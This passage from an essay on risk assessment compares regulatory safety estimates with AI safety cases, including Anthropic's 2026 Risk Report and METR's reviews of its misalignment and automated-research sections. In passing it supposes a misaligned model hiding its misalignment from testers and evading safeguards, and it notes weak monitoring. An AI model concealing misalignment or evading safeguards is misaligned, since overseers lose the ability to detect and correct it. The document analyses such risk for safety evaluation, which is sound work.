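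In a cancer assessment, an underestimate of one factor can be offset by an overestimate of another, so the product of five separate 95% bounds is almost certainly high enough. In a safety case where every claim is essential, though, one false claim can defeat the conclusion however cautious the others are, so each added claim increases the doubt about the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues point out that several independent arguments for the same claim would help. They also suggest having a panel of language models assign the probabilities, which would make the figures easier to reproduce. But similar models can share a mistake, as ensembles of reward models did, and repeating the exercise would then reproduce the mistake.

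### Accepting a low risk as a best guess

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. Its conclusion about misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Another is that, if such misalignment does exist, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

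These two claims back each other up, which is better than an argument that fails if any one claim is false. If, purely for illustration, "very unlikely" means a 5% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards contain it, the chance of uncontained misalignment is 2%. But a model that can hide its misalignment from testers may also be unusually good at evading safeguards, so the 60% has to describe how well the safeguards work against models of that kind, not against an average one.

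Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". According to the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the same report also raised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons, after the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. As with the ageing fuel pellets, the earlier estimate was too low because the analysis had left something out.

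In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

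Their doubt about detection explains how someone can agree that the risk is low without accepting that conclusion as an upper bound. Suppose a reviewer is initially 90% sure that the risk is low, and the company's methods would give a "low" result 99% of the time if it were. If the methods would also give a "low" result 60% of the time when the risk was high, that result raises the reviewer's confidence only to 94%. If they would give it just 5% of the time when the risk was high, confidence rises to 99.4%. Low risk is the best guess in both cases, but only the second result greatly reduces the chance that the risk is high.

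Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, with no chance to examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which put the risk from models automating research at "very low". METR (2026) agreed with that rating but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

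By November the margin had narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data and again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to trigger caution before the danger arrives, so a best guess that the risk is still low can't show that a model hasn't crossed it.

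Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet provide the missing bound. She thinks it is hard to set a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI research might suddenly accelerate itself. She also finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. A regulator used to Appendix K would be returning to an earlier stage, when researchers are still working out what to measure.

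### What case histories can establish

The methylene chloride case is evidence against the view that a chain of cautious steps always produces an extreme overestimate, and the ageing fuel pellets show that a calculation with a stated 95% probability can omit something important. But critics and defenders choose their cases to make a point, so the cases don't show how often such overestimates or omissions occur.

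Regulators can rarely check their risk estimates against the true risk. By the EPA's cautious estimate, several dozen airborne toxic substances together caused fewer than 2,000 of the 850,000 cancers that Americans developed each year. That share, less than a quarter of 1%, is too small to separate from ordinary variation, so cancer statistics would have looked the same even if the estimate had been ten times too high.

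Finkel reports that, for about two dozen substances with both animal and human risk measurements, cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well on average with the cancers observed in people. This is evidence that the extrapolation doesn't generally exaggerate risk by a large amount, though it doesn't test the exposure estimates. Large errors in both directions could also cancel out in the average and still put the substances in the wrong order. Most of the human data came from small groups of fairly healthy workers, who may have been at less risk than the public.

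A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it drew some confidence from weeks of deployment without a major incident. If the chance of an incident is the same every week, ten weeks without one give a 95% upper confidence limit of 26% on the weekly chance. If the weekly chance were 26%, the chance of at least one incident in the next ten weeks would be 95%. A longer record would lower the limit, but developers often replace a model within months, and the old model's record doesn't bound the risk from a more capable one.
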